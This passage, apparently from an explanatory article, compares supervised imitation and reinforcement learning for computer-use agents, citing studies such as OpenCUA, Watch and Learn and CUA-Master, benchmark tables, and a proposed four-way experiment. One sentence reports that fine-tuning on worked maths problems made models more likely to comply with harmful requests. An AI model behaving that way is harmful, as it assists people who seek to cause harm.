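| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 80 |

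Varied instructions largely solved the problem of new commands but did almost nothing for the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where written reasoning did help. Variety seems to teach a model to read the instructions, while reasoning gives it a method that still works with unfamiliar numbers. Similarly, in TimeWarp, recordings of all six designs helped the main agent only when they included the expert's reasoning.

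These results show that SFT can do more than memorise, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. SFT may therefore have only transferred what that model had already learned.

The competing method was also at a disadvantage. In Sokoban, it rewarded the model for matching the expert's move, not for solving the puzzle, so that model wasn't learning from the consequences of its moves either. The comparison also didn't include reinforcement learning with varied instructions.

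### Which examples, and for how long

Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from skipping some examples. GRPO skips tasks that a model always solves or always fails, whereas SFT learns from every example. To test whether this difference matters, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, had models attempt each training example eight times and classed an example as hard if every attempt failed.

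Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on hard photographs raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points, but lowered it by 14.1 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. When the researchers removed just the hard examples from ordinary SFT, average accuracy on four tests with unfamiliar material rose from 57.6% to 61.1%, compared with 59.5% for GRPO. (The published average of 62.1% doesn't match the four scores behind it.)

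This remedy may not suit computer-use agents. The examples an agent always gets wrong may include the long checkouts and recoveries from errors it most needs to learn. To find those examples with this method, the agent must also attempt each task, and a judge must score the result. That is easy with a photograph, but for a computer task the software has to be running.

The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 worked mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its other skills had improved little or worsened. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have underestimated how much the training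 improved other skills.

More training helped only with good examples and a capable model. Training on a set of lower-quality solutions reduced the coding score to 20.4%, and smaller models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Training on the worked problems also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues studied when supervised fine-tuning generalises, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better.

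All three replies are better evidence about changed instructions and unfamiliar material than about compounding error. A wrong label for one photograph doesn't affect the next. A mistake in Sokoban can be permanent, because a player can't pull a box back out of a corner. Yet the Qwen model solved 98% of familiar puzzles after learning from only 3,981 expert moves. With one box on a six-by-six grid, a mistake can lead to far fewer situations than it can on a desktop.

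### Desktop agents that learned by imitation

*OpenCUA* shows how much imitation can achieve on live software. Its dataset contains 22,625 recordings of people using their own Windows, Mac and Ubuntu computers. The tasks covered more than 140 applications and 190 websites and averaged 18.6 steps.

The annotators were allowed to make mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the screens before and after each action, marked mistaken or unnecessary steps, and wrote reasoning for the others. Training skipped the marked actions, but the reasoning for a later step could describe the mistake and how to correct it. The recordings therefore kept some recoveries that a dataset without mistakes would leave out.

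Adding reasoning had a large effect. An agent trained on about 27,000 recordings of screens and actions alone completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about the same number of recordings, but with reasoning and the rest of the training method, completed 18.5%. In a narrower comparison, adding reasoning that checks for errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

More recordings also helped. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu recordings and 18.5% after 20,000 more were added. Most of the added recordings came from Windows and Mac computers, but the test ran on Ubuntu, so some of what the agent learned must carry over between systems with different menus and layouts.

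Larger models did better still. On OSWorld-Verified, the 32-billion-parameter version completed 34.8% of tasks, up from 3.9% for the model it started from, and the 72-billion-parameter version completed 45.0%, up from 5.0%. Their training also included general text, images and practice at locating buttons, so the recordings don't account for the whole gain.

These agents were still fragile. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter agent attempted each task 16 times with no randomness in its choices. The starting conditions differed only in small details, such as the date. The agent completed 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% in at least one of the 16 runs.

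Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 also helped little, increasing the largest agent's score by only 0.1 points. Its creators say this is because most tasks need fewer than 50 steps, and current agents often fail to notice their mistakes or get stuck in loops. Imitation isn't necessarily to blame, because Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 43.9% to 41.5% with the same change.

Videos can supply many more demonstrations. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) converted 53,125 YouTube tutorials into trajectories. A video shows the screen but doesn't list the clicks, so the researchers trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action between two consecutive screenshots. They also labelled the same videos with an older method, TongUI. The table shows success rates in per cent.

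| Agent and test | No video training | TongUI labels | Inverse dynamics labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

Both cases used the same videos and the same kind of training, so for UI-TARS, the labels determined whether imitation helped or did harm. On a separate test of web actions, the inverse dynamics model got 91.7% of actions completely right, compared with 72.3% for TongUI. If errors were independent, 91.7% accuracy would still leave only 42% of ten-step trajectories free of errors, so better labels might bring further gains.

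### Recordings that came from live software

Recorded and interactive training can overlap. Besides human recordings, OpenCUA's 72-billion-parameter agent learned from 8,000 trajectories that another AI agent had produced in a live Ubuntu environment. The 32-billion-parameter agent's score of 34.8% is therefore better evidence of what human recordings can teach.

Watch and Learn also depended on live software, but indirectly. The inverse dynamics model that labeled its videos learned from about 600,000 examples, which an automated browser had gathered by clicking, typing and scrolling on real web pages. The agents were trained on the videos and not on these examples, but the accuracy of the video labels depended on them.

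An agent can also imitate examples that start from its own mistakes, as in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents*, or imitate its own successes, which accounted for most of DigiRL's gain. Results like these suggest that imitation works much better when the examples include situations the agent itself reaches.

In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several of these approaches. They found tasks in tutorial videos, built new tasks from them, and had agents attempt them in virtual machines. When an attempt failed, a model identified the first mistake, the system restored the machine to a state saved before it, and the agent tried again with feedback on what had gone wrong. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate about 115,000 trajectories, then trained it further on about 12,000 tasks with reinforcement learning.

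On the easier tests, the gains from imitation had begun to level off by the end of the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning then added about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks with longer tasks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam.

This fits the view that imitation leaves something out, but there are other explanations. The last stage added more computing as well as a new method, and no comparison agent used the same amount of computing for further imitation. The system had also removed failed branches from the trajectories it collected in virtual machines, keeping only the most efficient successful route. That left the agent fewer examples of recovery to imitate, so reinforcement learning may have had more to add.

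### Why the leading scores don't settle the question

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published scores for a range of agents they had tested themselves. Some of those scores are below, in per cent. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 64.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-CUA-397B | 84.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 59.0 |
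| CUA-Master-27B | 80.2 | 36.9 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 59.3 | – |

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't fully disclose the data and methods they use to train their models. Claude Opus 5 may have learned from human recordings, its own attempts, practice in copies of common programs, or all of these, so its score is compatible with either side of the debate. Even if a company said it had used reinforcement learning, we wouldn't know how much of the score came from it, or what the same effort spent on recordings would have achieved.

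The test conditions add uncertainty. OpenCUA-72B scored 59.3% here and 45.0% in its creators' tests, a difference about as large as the gain from reinforcement learning in CUA-Master. A high score is also weak evidence that an agent can handle redesigned software, as D'Oro and colleagues showed with their replay script.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start with one model and one set of tasks, and train it in four ways:

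| Training | Who reaches the situations in the data | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of expert recordings | The expert | The expert's actions |
| Expert corrections | The agent, until the expert takes over | The expert's actions after that point |
| Filtered cloning | The agent | Its own successful actions |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent | Rewards for success and failure |

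Researchers would train an agent with each method twice, once on a single design of the software and once on several, keeping the total number of trajectories the same. They would then test every agent on the familiar design, on a design not used in training, and with pop-ups and delays. Another test would start each agent on the wrong screen, after a mistake it could still fix.

If cloning from recordings of several designs did as well as reinforcement learning on all these tests, the main problem would be narrow recordings. If expert corrections closed a gap that remained after training on varied recordings, the agent would have needed examples from the situations it gets into itself, but not rewards. If reinforcement learning did better than both, that would suggest that the agent benefits from rewards, including by learning from failure.

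A fair comparison would be difficult. A failed attempt and an expert recording don't contain the same information, so equal numbers of trajectories don't mean equal data. Live attempts also take much more computing than reading stored files. Researchers could report two comparisons, one with equal numbers of trajectories and one with equal total computing, including the computing used to produce the data. The expert's reasoning should come from people, or from a model that hasn't practised the tasks by reinforcement learning. Otherwise the cloned agent would benefit from another model's trial and error.

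The tests would also have to be large. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 65% would take about 750 attempts per agent, if the difference must be at least twice its standard error. Each method would need several training runs too, since two runs of the same method can produce different agents.

Existing studies each contain part of this design. Chu and colleagues used equal computing power and tested an unfamiliar rule, but they trained on only one rule and did not test redesigned software. Lauffer and colleagues compared expert corrections with nearly equal numbers of complete expert trajectories. This comes closest to isolating the effect of training on situations the agent itself reaches, but their agents fixed code. WebGym tested its agent on unfamiliar websites but did not compare it with an agent trained by imitation on the same tasks. Gan and colleagues compared live practice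 with and without interruptions, but did not train an agent to imitate recordings of people handling interruptions.

TimeWarp would be the easiest to extend because it already has recordings of the same goals in all six designs. Researchers could train one agent on recordings of five designs and another by reinforcement learning on the same five, then test both on the sixth. TimeWarp has 103 test goals, so 750 attempts would mean seven or eight tries at each, although repeating a goal provides less information than trying a new one.
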